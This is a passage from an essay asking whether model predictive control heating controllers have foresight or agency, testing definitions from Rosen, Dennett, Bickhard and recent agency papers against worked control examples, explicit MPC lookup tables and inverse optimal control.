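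The controller fits Daniel Dennett's definition of *Popperian creatures* even better. Dennett classifies creatures by how they find good behavior. Skinnerian creatures try out actions in the world and repeat the ones that work. Popperian creatures first try out actions in an inner environment and discard the bad ones. He named them after Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead. The inner environment has to contain a good deal of information about the outer one for the rehearsal to be useful. Dennett thought that many animals, including some invertebrates, could do this to some extent.

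In the cold-night example, the controller rejects waiting without anyone having to sit in the cold. A typical solver doesn't simulate the alternatives one at a time, so "trying out" may be the wrong phrase. But an engineer could replace the solver with a slower program that does, and the heating would hardly change. It would be strange if that replacement made the controller a Popperian creature when it wasn't one before.

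### Definitions of agency

Recent definitions of agency also rely on models and predictions, and several use the thermostat as an example of a non-agent. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) set out three conditions in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. An agent must be able to create a model of the world that includes its own place in it, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

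Adlam and colleagues give the example of choosing between walking to campus and taking the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet counts as −10 and exercise counts as +5. Walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The person takes the bus if that is worth more than −3. An MPC controller does the same kind of calculation with the sign reversed, since minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing its negative. A standard controller uses a single forecast instead of probabilities, but Adlam and colleagues also drop the probabilities to simplify their argument.

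One argument that no purely quantum system can be an agent is based on copying. To compare two actions, an agent has to run its model twice from the same starting point, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. An ordinary computer can make copies, so this does not affect the controller. The requirement that an agent be able to *create* a model is harder for the controller to meet, because refinery engineers create the model and the controller only updates its estimate of the present state. The software in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets* comes closer because it refits its model every hour.

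A thermostat does not meet these conditions. Adlam and colleagues classify it as a *simple reflex agent*, Russell and Norvig's term in their AI textbook for a system that responds to the current input by fixed rules. They say their own notion of agency is closest to the textbook's *utility-based agents* and describes the agency people show in everyday deliberation. They also argue that a stored table of responses could not replace a model in a complex environment, which matters for controllers that use such tables.

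Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, say that a system has *functional agency* if it satisfies three conditions. It generates actions towards an objective, using information from its environment. It represents relationships between actions and outcomes, which they call having an outcome model. It adapts its behavior when the outcome model changes, so that it keeps performing well on the objective. Their table comparing several systems lists "none" for the thermostat under both outcome model and adaptation. They say that any model the thermostat has is implicit in its design.

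An MPC controller has an explicit model. This model belongs to the middle of the three levels that Miehling and colleagues distinguish, because it predicts the effects of interventions, such as what the temperature would be if the controller applied a given heating power. A correlation between heating and temperature would not be enough to predict this, because heating is often highest when the house is coldest.

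The cold room from the previous section, which starts five degrees below the setpoint, illustrates adaptation. The old plan was an input of 3 and then 1. If a new heater warms the room by two degrees per unit of input instead of one, that plan leaves the room one degree too warm after the first step and three degrees too warm after the second, for a cost of 20. Once the software has refitted the model, the best plan is about 2.1 and then 0.3, with a cost of about 5.2. A controller that does not update its own model adapts in this way only after engineers update the model.

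For functional agency, Miehling and colleagues require a system to be autonomous in its means but say explicitly that it need not generate its own goals. A controller can therefore qualify even if somebody else chose its setpoint.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, exclude the thermostat for a different reason. They say it only reacts, because it has no internal dynamics with which to evaluate alternative possibilities or act on them "with intentionality". An MPC controller works by evaluating alternatives. It may still fail to act on them "with intentionality", but that phrase is not part of their formal test.

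The test sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems have no memory and map inputs directly to outputs. Class II systems have internal states, so their response also depends on earlier inputs, but the rule that determines it is fixed. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule, and only these systems can be agents. A refinery controller with a fixed model seems to belong to Class II, while a heating controller that refits its model from the results of its own heating seems to belong to Class III. This is an odd distinction to use for foresight, because both controllers plan ahead in the same way. One of the paper's own Class III examples, an electrical component that adjusts its sensitivity based on its recent activity, makes no predictions.

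### Which definitions the controller can refute

If an MPC controller has neither foresight nor agency, then no condition it meets is sufficient for either. Such a condition could still be necessary, meaning that nothing has foresight or agency without it. For example, having four sides is necessary for being a square, even though a long thin rectangle also has four sides.

| Criterion | What it is offered as | Ordinary thermostat | MPC controller |
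|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen: acts on the predictions of a model it contains | A definition of an anticipatory system, so sufficient | No | Yes |
| Butz, Sigaud and Gérard: behavior depends on predictions, expectations or beliefs | A definition of anticipatory behavior, so sufficient | No | Yes |
| Pezzulo: represents what does not exist yet, from within, to guide action | A definition of a mind, so sufficient | No | Yes, unless starting from measurements disqualifies it |
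| Dennett: tries out actions in an inner environment | A description of Popperian creatures, so sufficient for being one | No | Yes, on a loose reading of "tries out" |
| Adlam and colleagues: models the world, compares actions, takes the best | Necessary for agency | No | Yes, if it may receive its model from engineers |
| Miehling and colleagues: pursues an objective, has an outcome model, adapts | Sufficient for functional agency | No | Yes, most clearly if it refits its model |
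| Kagan and colleagues: changes its own rule of response | Necessary for agency | No | Only if it refits its model |

Adlam and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether their three conditions are sufficient for agency. They introduce the conditions as necessary, but also describe them as characterizing a minimal form of agency, which suggests that a system meeting all three would have at least that form. If so, the controller is a test case for their account as well.

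Even the sufficient conditions are mostly sufficient for something other than foresight. Rosen can call the controller an anticipatory system, and Miehling and colleagues can credit it with functional agency, because these are technical terms and the people who introduce them may define them as they like. But using the technical term to explain the ordinary one causes problems. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, says that Rosen's theory provides the conceptual basis for foresight studies, the field that examines how people and organizations can think about the future. If foresight is supposed to be basically anticipation in Rosen's sense, it is fair to ask whether the controller has foresight, though Louie doesn't quite say that every anticipatory system does.

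### Three claims that cannot all be true

The problem then comes down to three claims, each of which has some appeal:

1. Whatever contains a predictive model and acts on its predictions has foresight.
2. An MPC controller contains a predictive model and acts on its predictions.
3. An MPC controller has no foresight.

Any two of these three claims rule out the third. Using "foresight" in a thin sense in the first claim and a rich sense in the last could avoid the conflict, but the first claim would then apply only to thin foresight, and we still wouldn't know what rich foresight consists of.

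Anyone who denies that having a predictive model and acting on its predictions are enough for foresight has to say what is missing. It must be something that the controller lacks and that people have when they take an umbrella because it looks like rain. It should also have some connection with foresight. According to an old story, the Academy defined man as a featherless biped, then added "with broad nails" after Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. The added condition excluded the chicken without explaining anything about human beings.

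Anyone who denies that the controller contains a predictive model and acts on its predictions has to explain what the 24 stored temperatures are, if they aren't predictions. Engineers compare them with the thermometer and call them wrong by 0.6 degrees, which is hard to make sense of if they are not about anything. Perhaps only the engineers predict, and the computer just does arithmetic for them. But dismissing the controller's predictions as arithmetic is close to dismissing human predictions as nerve cells firing, and few people who deny foresight to the controller want to deny it to themselves.

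Finally, one can deny the last claim and say that the controller does have foresight. This doesn't imply that the controller is conscious, cares about the cold or has purposes of its own. But anyone who takes this view has to explain why the idea sounds so silly and set a lower limit on what counts as foresight. If a controller has foresight because it contains a model in Rosen's sense, then perhaps the poinsettia, the enzyme and the warm wire in an old thermostat do too, and the word is not much use for describing what is special about the cat.

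## Whether the simulated trajectory counts as a prediction

Someone can accept Rosen's definition of anticipation and still deny that a heating controller meets it, arguing that the controller doesn't predict anything. On this view, the computer stores numbers that engineers read as future temperatures, and only the engineers predict. Whether this is right depends on what could make a number in a computer's memory a prediction.

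### Four questions about a stored number

Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, asks what makes one state an anticipation of another. He thinks the answer depends on what causes what in the system, so an observer can't make a stone anticipatory by choosing to see it that way. For the same reason, an equation containing predictions has to capture those causes, not just describe the system's behavior. He divides the problem into four questions: what makes the state an anticipation rather than a memory, what makes it about one object rather than another, what ties it to a particular time, and what gives it its content, for example that a light will be green rather than red.

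Chrisley suggests that how a state is used may settle whether it is an anticipation. If a state makes me put out my hand in the right position to catch a ball, we can understand it as anticipating that a ball will come past. Suppose that at six in the evening the heating controller's computer contains the number 19.5 twice, once in tonight's plan as the indoor temperature at midnight and once in a log of last night's temperatures. The log entry works as a memory, since it only helps to fit the model. The plan entry works as an anticipation because it counts towards the objective function, and the controller would heat more now if a colder forecast lowered it.

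How a controller uses a number can't settle which room the number is about, because controllers in two identical apartments could hold the same numbers. Philosophers often settle such cases by looking for a causal link to the object, but a future state can't cause anything now. Chrisley points out that objects persist, so the ball that will pass me in two seconds has already affected my eye. In the same way, the room that will be at 19.5 °C at midnight is the room whose thermometer the controller has just read. Some anticipations have no such link. If I expect a car in front of me on tomorrow's drive to work, I have no particular car in mind, and Chrisley suggests that I anticipate whichever car fits the description. The outdoor temperature forecast is similar, because it concerns whatever air surrounds the house at midnight, and at six o'clock that air may still be far away.

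The time a number in the simulated trajectory refers to depends partly on how the controller uses the number and partly on when it computes it. The sixth number in an hourly plan always refers to the temperature six hours ahead, and it refers to the temperature at midnight only because the controller computed it at 6 p.m.

Chrisley thinks the question about content is probably the hardest. A theory on which a representation is about whatever caused it won't work for anticipations. Evolutionary theories do better. On such a theory, a state of an animal's nervous system could mean that a predator is about to attack if earlier states of the same kind regularly occurred ten seconds before an attack, and if this helps explain why the animals that had them survived and passed them on. A controller has no such ancestry, but its model is fitted in a somewhat similar way. Out of many possible sets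 of parameters, the software kept the one whose outputs came closest to the temperatures the thermometer later showed.

In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) objects to this kind of appeal to history by imagining a lion that comes into existence by chance and is identical, molecule for molecule, to one in the zoo. On an evolutionary theory, its organs have no functions, although they work just as well. Likewise, if an installer typed in the right parameters by luck, the controller would heat the house just as well, and it would be odd to say its predictions had no content. The history may explain why the numbers are reliable without making them about the temperature.

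Chrisley also has a more general worry that perhaps we can reinterpret every anticipation as a statement about the present. The animal's state could mean "a predator is now thirty seconds away" instead of "a predator will be here in thirty seconds", and he isn't sure that anything important depends on which we choose. The reinterpretation is less simple for the controller. Given its state at six o'clock, the house could be at 19.5 °C at midnight, or at 16 °C if the heating stays off. A statement about the present would therefore have to cover both the house and the plan, which will change.

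### Forecast, conditional or instruction

We can read the predicted temperatures as a *forecast* of what will happen, a *conditional* statement about what would happen if the controller carried out its whole plan, or an *instruction* for the plant to follow.

Case A, the room that starts five degrees too cold, shows the problem with reading the simulated trajectory as a forecast. The controller plans an input of 3 and then 1, with predicted errors of −2 and −1. Even with a perfect model and no disturbance, it applies 1.2 instead of 1 at the second step, which brings the error to −0.8 instead of −1.

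| | Error after step 1 | Error after step 2 | Error after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted at the start | −2 | −1 | beyond the horizon |
| Predicted after step 1 | | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Predicted after step 2 | | | −0.32 |
| Actual | −2 | −0.8 | −0.32 |

The −1 was false as a forecast because the controller planned again, not because of the model or the weather. Replanning is part of the method, which *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) defines as producing a feedback controller by repeatedly solving *open-loop* problems. An open-loop plan fixes all its inputs in advance and makes no allowance for later measurements. In case A, shifting the horizon is enough to change the second input.

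Chrisley argues that a system whose outputs affect its later inputs has to anticipate its own outputs if it is to anticipate its own future properly. A standard MPC controller does this, but slightly wrongly, because it has a model of the room and no model of its own replanning. (Some controllers do allow for their later decisions.)

The discrepancy is often small. With a three-step horizon, the controller in case A would plan a second input of about 1.15 and apply about 1.18. With an infinite horizon the two would agree exactly, because moving the horizon forward by one step changes nothing. A real controller with a horizon of 24 or 48 steps should therefore follow the early part of its plan closely, as long as its model and the weather forecast are good. The end of the plan is more misleading as a forecast. A 24-hour plan made at six in the evening may let the house cool just before six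 the next evening, because the controller's objective doesn't count how cold the house is after that. By the next afternoon the horizon extends into the following day, so the controller keeps the heating on and the house doesn't cool as planned.

The conditional reading does not have this problem. "If the controller applied 3 and then 1, the error would be −1" is true, since −5 + 3 + 1 = −1, and it remains true when the controller applies 1.2 instead. It would be false only if the model were wrong about the room. Similarly, a doctor who says an infection will spread without treatment and then treats it hasn't made a false prediction.

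Much of what we call foresight in people is conditional, though one might object that a conditional isn't really a prediction. Someone takes an umbrella because they would get wet without it, and then they don't get wet. If foresight required a true forecast of what will happen, this person would have no foresight about getting wet.

Reading the trajectory as an instruction fits the start of the plan. Findeisen (2005) studied controllers that solve the optimization problem only at certain moments and apply the resulting input open-loop until the next calculation. In the Indiana house, the first planned temperature was also an instruction, because the computer sent it to the thermostat. This reading fits later inputs less well, because the controller usually replaces them before they are due to be applied.

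The simulated trajectory can be both an instruction and a prediction, just as train drivers use a timetable to know when to arrive and passengers use it to know when the train will come. If the trajectory were only an instruction, it could be neither true nor false, and the controller wouldn't be predicting. The two roles involve different errors, which *Towards the Self-constructive Brain* (2016) separates in a model of a system that learns to act. *Prediction error* is the difference between what happened and what the system predicted, and it adjusts the part of the system that predicts. *Performance error* is the difference between the system's goal and what happened, and it adjusts the part that chooses actions.

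When the open window leaves the room in case A at −3 instead of the predicted −2, the prediction error is −1 and the performance error is 3. An MPC controller lowers its later predictions by one degree because of the prediction error and heats the room because of the performance error, though it doesn't necessarily learn from either. If the −2 had been only an instruction, missing it would have justified heating the room more but not revising the predictions.

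### Whether the controller compares futures

People often plan by imagining several courses of action and picking the one that turns out best. An MPC controller may not work this way, depending on how its software solves the optimization problem. The textbook chapter *What Is Nonlinear Model Predictive Control?* credits Propoi's early paper with the approach that now predominates in MPC for nonlinear plants, which is to turn a control problem that unfolds over time into a static optimization problem. The computer then looks for the best values for a list of numbers, much as it would in a problem that didn't involve time.

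In what engineers call the *condensed* formulation, even the predicted states disappear. In case A, we can replace $x_1$ with $u_0 - 5$ and $x_2$ with $u_0 + u_1 - 5$, which gives

$$J = 3u_0^2 + 2u_0u_1 + 2u_1^2 - 20u_0 - 10u_1 + 50$$

This formula contains only inputs. Setting its two derivatives to zero gives $3u_0 + u_1 = 10$ and $u_0 + 2u_1 = 5$, so the answer is again 3 and then 1. A program could compute a heating of 3 from the measured error of −5 without storing the −2 or the −1.

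When there are constraints, solving two equations is usually not enough, and the software needs a *quadratic-programming solver*, which minimizes a quadratic cost under linear constraints. Many solvers improve a plan step by step. A simple one might start with no heating and repeatedly change the inputs in the direction in which the cost falls fastest. With a suitable step size, it would go from (0, 0) to (2, 1), then (2.6, 1.2), then (2.8, 1.2), and gradually approach (3, 1). The cost would fall from 50 to 18, then 15.4, then 15.12, and approach 15. At each point the solver needs only the slope of the cost, so it doesn't compare two plans and choose between them.

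Some controllers do simulate alternatives. In *model predictive path integral control*, a sampling method popular in robotics, the computer generates many random variations on a plan, runs each through the model and adds up its cost. It then averages the plans, giving low-cost plans far more weight than high-cost ones. Suppose it generates only two plans for the cold room, (4, 0) and (2, 2). The first leads to errors of −1 and −1, the second to errors of −3 and −1. Both cost 18, so they get equal weight, and their average is (3, 1), which is the best plan. The computer therefore steers towards a future different from the two it simulated and evaluated.

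If a definition of foresight required this sort of simulation, the sampling controller would have foresight and the condensed one might not. Chrisley's insistence on real causes also supports this distinction, because a predicted temperature that the computer never stores can't cause anything.

I don't think a definition should turn on this difference. Given enough samples, the sampling controller would heat the room in nearly the same way as the condensed one, and the two would respond alike to a new forecast, a different heater or a change in the weights. It isn't enough to say that they behave alike in ordinary use, since a heat anticipator also passes for a predictor until somebody changes the furnace. But no comparable test separates the two controllers. The condensed formula also still contains the information about the future, in a different form. For the cold night, it is

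$$J = 3u_0^2 + 2u_0u_1 + 2u_1^2 - 8u_0 - 8u_1 + 16$$

and the two eights are there because the forecast is for a loss of four degrees. It seems more reasonable to ask whether information about the plant's later states affects the choice of action than whether the computer stores it as a list of temperatures. (A controller that looks up its inputs in a table is a harder case, because it doesn't run a model at all.)

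Sampling makes some practical difference. When two very different plans are both good, a step-by-step solver tends to find whichever is closer to its starting point, while a sampling controller may average the two into a bad one. For example, if a car could pass a tree on either side, the average of the two paths could lead straight into the tree. But this difference is in how well the methods optimize, and it hardly suggests that only the sampling controller has foresight.

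### Being wrong for the controller itself

A prediction must be able to be wrong. Engineers can say that the controller's predictions are wrong, but Bickhard argues in *Robots and Representations* that something is a representation *for a system* only if it can be true or false for that system, not just for a designer or observer. The system itself must be able to detect the error, at least sometimes.

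He thinks that fairly simple robots can do this. A robot's actions affect its surroundings, which affect its sensors and so its internal state. Before it acts, the robot can set a pointer to the internal state that the action should lead to. If it ends up in a different state, the pointer was wrong, and the robot can register this without an outside observer. Such pointers also help with choices. A frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk can choose between flicking out its tongue and jumping into the water based on the outcome indicated for each.

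Bickhard's pointers are conditional. They indicate what will follow *if* the robot acts in a certain way, and they can form chains in which one action's outcome makes another action possible. The plan in case A is such a chain, in which heating by 3 leads to −2 and then heating by 1 leads to −1. So the conditional reading, which the mismatch between plan and execution did not refute, is also the one that fits Bickhard's account.

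The controller passes this test fairly easily, because its bias correction compares a predicted thermometer reading with an actual one, and both numbers are inside the computer. A system that does this can detect its own errors without stepping outside itself to compare its representations with the world. This matters because, according to an old skeptical argument that Bickhard takes seriously, we can never detect our own errors, since we can't step outside ourselves to make that comparison.

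But the same feature limits what the controller can be wrong about. Suppose someone mounts the thermometer above a radiator, where it reads 20 °C while the rest of the room is at 17 °C. If the readings match the predictions, the controller will detect no error, even though the occupants are cold. If we go by the errors it can detect, the controller predicts its next reading, not the temperature of the room. Bickhard argues that three dots stand for the letter *s* in Morse code only because people already know the dots, the letter and the connection between them. Similarly, the reading stands for the temperature of the room only because engineers connect the two.

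The controller also checks its predictions only at short range. At six o'clock it predicts the temperature at midnight, at seven it replaces that prediction, and it does so several more times before midnight. It then compares the midnight reading with a recent prediction, and has usually discarded the one from six o'clock. Comparing the reading with that old prediction would show little anyway, because the plan has changed since then. If the model is bad at predicting 24 hours ahead, the controller can detect this only indirectly, through small errors along the way.

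Controllers respond to errors in different ways. Bickhard connects error with learning: "Only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned." The usual bias correction leaves the model unchanged, so a refinery controller may make the same mistake the next day. The heating software that refits its model every hour learns from its errors in Bickhard's sense, though only modestly.

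In his later article, Bickhard sets a stricter standard by tying error to a system's own survival. A candle flame helps keep itself going because its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh oxygen, but burning is all it can do. A bacterium can switch between activities, swimming on while it is heading towards more sugar and tumbling when it is heading towards less. Swimming helps it survive only in the right conditions, so by swimming it implicitly treats its surroundings as suitable, and it can be wrong. The heating controller's errors don't threaten its own survival, because the computer runs just as well in a cold house. Bickhard also requires that representation can arise from things that don't yet represent anything, whereas the controller got its model from engineers who already knew what it was supposed to describe.

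Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, have a more general objection to attributing mental states to computers. They argue that describing a physical system as a computer always depends on an observer's choices about where the system ends, which physical states to treat as the same and how to interpret them. They also repeat John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. Their subject is consciousness, and the remark is a poor guide to prediction, because a computer can forecast rain well without making anyone wet. Their argument about interpretation is more relevant, as the thermometer above the radiator shows. But observers can't interpret the numbers however they like, because the wiring and the program determine which number the computer compares with the thermometer reading and which one sets the heating, whatever anybody thinks the numbers mean.

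Bickhard's stricter standard seems to me to combine being wrong with having something to lose by it. The controller's prediction of −2 was wrong when the thermometer showed −3, and the controller corrected for the error, although it had nothing to lose. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), which draws on Bickhard, separates the two. It reserves agency for systems that produce and maintain the organization with which they anticipate, and for which the success or failure of an anticipation matters. It doesn't count a regulator that uses a fixed model supplied by its designer as an agent, but it allows that such a regulator may predict future states.

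## Computing ahead or looking up a stored answer

A controller that looks up its heating settings in a table has no simulated trajectory to interpret. It reads the thermometer, finds the matching entry and sets the heating, yet its settings can be identical to those of a controller that plans. The two-step heating problem is small enough to show how.

### The rule behind the plan

We solved the problem earlier for particular numbers, and the same steps work with letters. The best second input again removes half the remaining error, so $u_1 = -(x_1 + d_1)/2$. That leaves

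$$J = x_1^2 + u_0^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + d_1)^2, \qquad x_1 = x_0 + d_0 + u_0$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u_0$ to zero gives $3(x_0 + d_0 + u_0) + 2u_0 + d_1 = 0$, so the best first input is

$$u_0 = -0.6\,(x_0 + d_0) - 0.2\,d_1$$

In case A, where the room is five degrees too cold, the formula gives 3. On the cold night, with a forecast loss of four degrees at the second step, it gives 0.8. A controller that contained only this formula would heat the room exactly as the planning controller does, whatever the temperature and the forecast, without ever computing the second input or either predicted error.

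Without disturbances, the rule is just $u_0 = -0.6\,x_0$. Engineers call a controller whose input is a fixed multiple of the error a *proportional controller*, and the multiple is its *gain*. The float valve in a toilet tank is roughly one, since it opens wider the lower the water stands. A longer horizon changes only the gain:

| Horizon | Gain |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 2 steps | 3/5 = 0.6 |
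| 3 steps | 8/13 ≈ 0.615 |
| No end | ≈ 0.618 |

So all the extra planning changes one number, and after three steps it hardly changes even that. Forecasts fade in a similar way. With an endless horizon and a complete forecast, the rule becomes

$$u_0 = -0.618\,(x_0 + d_0) - 0.236\,d_1 - 0.090\,d_2 - 0.034\,d_3 - \ldots$$

Each step further into the future counts for about 38% as much as the one before. A cold spell ten steps away has a coefficient of about 0.00004, so it has almost no effect on what the controller does.

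Suppose the equipment can heat or cool by at most 2 per step. If there is no disturbance at the second step, the best first input is still the value the rule gives, capped at 2 in either direction. In case A, the controller applies 2 instead of 3.

A forecast makes the rule more complicated. Suppose the room is at the setpoint and will lose six degrees at the second step. The original rule gives a first input of 1.2, but the second step would then need 2.4, and only 2 is available. The best first input therefore rises to 1.33. If we write $a$ for $x_0 + d_0$, the complete set of rules for this room is:

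| Situation | First input |
|---|---|
| $3a + d_1$ and $a + 2d_1$ both lie between −10 and 10 | $-0.6a - 0.2d_1$ |
| $a + 2d_1$ is below −10, and $2a + d_1$ lies between −8 and 4 | $-(2a + d_1 + 2)/3$ |
| $a + 2d_1$ is above 10, and $2a + d_1$ lies between −4 and 8 | $-(2a + d_1 - 2)/3$ |
| Anything else, with $2a + d_1$ negative | 2 |
| Anything else, with $2a + d_1$ positive | −2 |

### Explicit MPC

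Larger problems have tables of the same kind. In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) gave an algorithm that computes the table for any plant with a linear model, limits on its inputs and states, and a quadratic cost. They showed that the resulting control law is always *piecewise linear* and continuous. This means the possible states divide into regions with flat boundaries, each region has its own linear rule, and the rules agree where regions meet. Engineers call a controller that stores such a table *explicit MPC*.

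Each region corresponds to a set of limits that the best plan reaches. Once we know which planned inputs are at a limit, we can find the others by solving linear equations, as in the room. Each of the room's two inputs can be at its upper limit, its lower limit or in between, which makes nine combinations. Several combinations give the same first input, so five rules are enough.

Such a table lets a cheap processor control a fast machine, because it replaces the optimization with a few comparisons and multiplications. In *Approximate explicit constrained linear model predictive control via orthogonal search tree*, Johansen and Grancharova computed tables for a standard test problem equivalent to controlling a cart on a frictionless track. The state is the cart's position and speed, the controller sets its acceleration, and both speed and acceleration have limits. The exact table has 13 regions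 with a horizon of two steps, 75 with six, 139 with ten and 205 with 20. Extending the horizon from 18 to 20 steps adds only two regions.

They also built an approximate version that divides the states into rectangular boxes. For the 20-step horizon it needed 148 boxes, and finding the right one took at most ten arithmetic operations. The inputs were off by about 0.01 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, and by 0.17 at worst. Greater accuracy required many more boxes. When they cut the permitted error in the cost function's value to 3% of the original, the number rose to 1,722.

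The cart has only two states. Johansen and Grancharova note that the memory a table needs typically grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Efficient Computation of Feedback Controllers for Constrained Systems*, Grieder (2004) adds that it may also grow exponentially with the complexity of the control objective, which in practice restricts explicit MPC to plants with simple models. The table's size is also hard to predict. In their lecture slides *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control*, Jones and Zeilinger show a problem with two states and one input whose table has 11, 39 or 315 regions depending on a single weight in the objective.

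If a heating controller plans 24 hourly inputs, each of which can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit, or between them, there are $3^{24}$ combinations, or about 282 billion. Many may never occur, but one in a thousand would still make 282 million regions. The table would have to be indexed by the 24 forecast values as well as the temperatures. For this controller, solving one optimization problem an hour is far easier than solving all of them in advance.

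### From a rule back to an objective

We can also start with a simple rule and look for an objective that makes it optimal. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear feedback rule minimizes some quadratic objective. For a plant with one input in continuous time, he found that a *stabilizing* rule, one that makes errors die out, does so if the feedback doesn't amplify the effect of a disturbance at any frequency. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems*, a short letter, discusses the somewhat different criterion for plants that change in steps, like the room.

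The room is easy to work out directly. If the objective weights squared errors by $q$ and squared inputs by $s$ and the horizon has no end, a gain of $K$ is optimal when

$$\frac{q}{s} = \frac{K^2}{1 - K}$$

Any proportional controller with a gain between 0 and 1 acts as if it were minimizing a weighted total of errors and heating over an infinite horizon. A gain of 0.5, for example, is optimal if errors count half as much as heating, and a gain of 0.8 is optimal if they count 3.2 times as much.

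Engineers can use this when a plant already has a linear controller that works well but doesn't account for limits. Di Cairano and Bemporad (2010), in *Model Predictive Control Tuning by Controller Matching*, chose the objective of an MPC controller so that it behaves like the existing controller whenever no limit is active. Their method could match some controllers only approximately. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, proved that MPC can match every stabilizing linear controller exactly. Each one has infinitely many suitable objectives.

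Some of these objectives are strange. With a gain of 1.5, the heating overshoots every time, so an error of −5 becomes 2.5, then −1.25. No choice of $q$ and $s$ makes this rule optimal, but Zanon and Bemporad also allow the objective to contain the product of error and input. Their construction gives, for instance, an objective that adds $63x^2 + 52xu + 12u^2$ at each step and $16x^2$ for the final state. The $52xu$ term is negative when the controller heats a cold room, so it rewards strong heating. An MPC controller with this objective reproduces the overshooting rule at every horizon.

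One of their proofs starts from an even odder objective, $(u + Kx)^2$, which penalizes any departure from the rule $u = -Kx$. A controller with this objective could simulate the next 20 steps and search through the possible plans, but it would choose the same input as the rule unless following the rule would violate a limit.

### Imitations and recordings

Another way to avoid optimizing online is to train a neural network on the controller's answers. Engineers solve the MPC problem for many different states and then adjust the network until it gives roughly the same first input for each. Parisini and Zoppoli published a version of this in 1995. Networks suit the task well because a common type consists of units that compute $\max(0, z)$, so their outputs are piecewise linear, just like the control law. For the room with a limit of 2 and no disturbance, two units are enough:

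$$u_0 = 2 - \max(0,\ 0.6x_0 + 2) + \max(0,\ 0.6x_0 - 2)$$

This gives 2 in case A and −0.6 for a room one degree too warm, exactly as MPC does. A large network is usually only approximately right but takes much less memory than a complete table.

*Data-enabled predictive control* keeps the optimization and drops the fitted model. Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler introduced it in 2019, building on a theorem by Willems and colleagues. According to the theorem, every possible course of a linear plant is a weighted sum of recorded ones, provided the recordings are varied enough. Three recordings are enough for two steps in the room:

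| Recording | Starting error | First input | Second input | Error after step 1 | Error after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To predict what happens to a room that starts at −5 and gets 3 and then 1 unit of heat, the controller adds −5 times A, 3 times B and 1 times C. The predicted errors are −5 + 3 = −2 and −5 + 3 + 1 = −1, the same as before. The computer stores no separate figure for how many degrees a unit of heat adds. If the plant is linear and the recordings have no noise, this controller and ordinary MPC choose the same inputs.

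The data-enabled controller almost certainly counts as predicting, since it computes future temperatures and uses them to choose its inputs. The recordings and the method for combining them serve as a model, and Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system probably covers them. The network is more like the table because it maps the present state directly to an input.

### Behavior or process

This creates a dilemma for anyone defining foresight. If foresight depends only on behavior, then any controller that heats the room in the same way as the planning controller has just as much foresight. In case A, a proportional controller with a gain of 0.6 qualifies. Since Zanon and Bemporad's result covers every stabilizing linear controller, the toilet valve may qualify too.

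If foresight depends on how a controller reaches its outputs, two controllers with identical outputs can differ in it. Suppose that in two identical apartments, one heating controller plans every 15 minutes and the other looks up the same answers from storage. The apartments' heating records would be identical, but on this view only the controller that plans would have foresight.

Some philosophers would accept this. Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass for intelligent in conversation by storing a sensible reply to everything anybody might say within a limited time. It would still not be intelligent, he argued, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. But if the same is true of foresight, we need to know which processes count. The controller that minimizes $(u + Kx)^2$ runs an elaborate predictive process, yet away from the limits the predictions have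 no effect on what it does. Conversely, programmers often make software faster by storing answers it has already computed. It would be odd to say that a planning controller lacks foresight for 15 minutes because it reused its answer from an earlier, identical situation.

The table also responds to a number that represents a future event, since its input of 0.8 on the cold night comes from a forecast of a four-degree loss. But it has no number for the outcome, which is the temperature the room will have if it heats or if it waits. That omission matters if foresight means acting on representations of future outcomes. A proportional controller doesn't have the forecast either, so it would leave the heating off until the cold arrived.

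### Whether the foresight was the designer's

The foresight behind a table arguably belongs to whoever made it. When an engineer computes the table for the cart, a program works out the best plan for every state the cart could be in, so the predicting happens elsewhere, before the cart uses the table. Similarly, someone who follows evacuation instructions in a fire may be relying on the foresight of whoever wrote them.

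This describes explicit MPC fairly well, but the engineer never anticipated tonight's cold front. They worked out what to do about any cold front, and the controller uses the table to apply that to tonight. An engineer who writes a planning controller also works out in general terms what it should do about cold fronts. The difference is how much of the calculation is left for the evening, which is a matter of degree.

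The reply also fails for rules that nobody computed. A technician can find a gain of 0.5 by trying several values until the room behaves well. The result matches a one-step MPC controller with equal weights, but nobody has used a model to predict anything, unless we count the technician's rough expectations. If we say that the computed gain has borrowed foresight and the discovered one has none, the only difference between them is their histories, which is the same problem as in Bickhard's example of the accidental lion.

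### Whether big tables are possible

Adlam and colleagues argue that a table storing the best action for every input would be "infeasible in any complex setting". In their example of choosing between walking and taking the bus, the table would need an entry for every variation in weather, bus reliability, timing and goals. They argue that to succeed across all of these, a system has to encode how each action changes the outcome, for example that rain makes walking worse. They conclude that such a system must, in effect, contain a world model. Given unfamiliar inputs or goals, a system with only a table could do no better than interpolate naively between stored cases.

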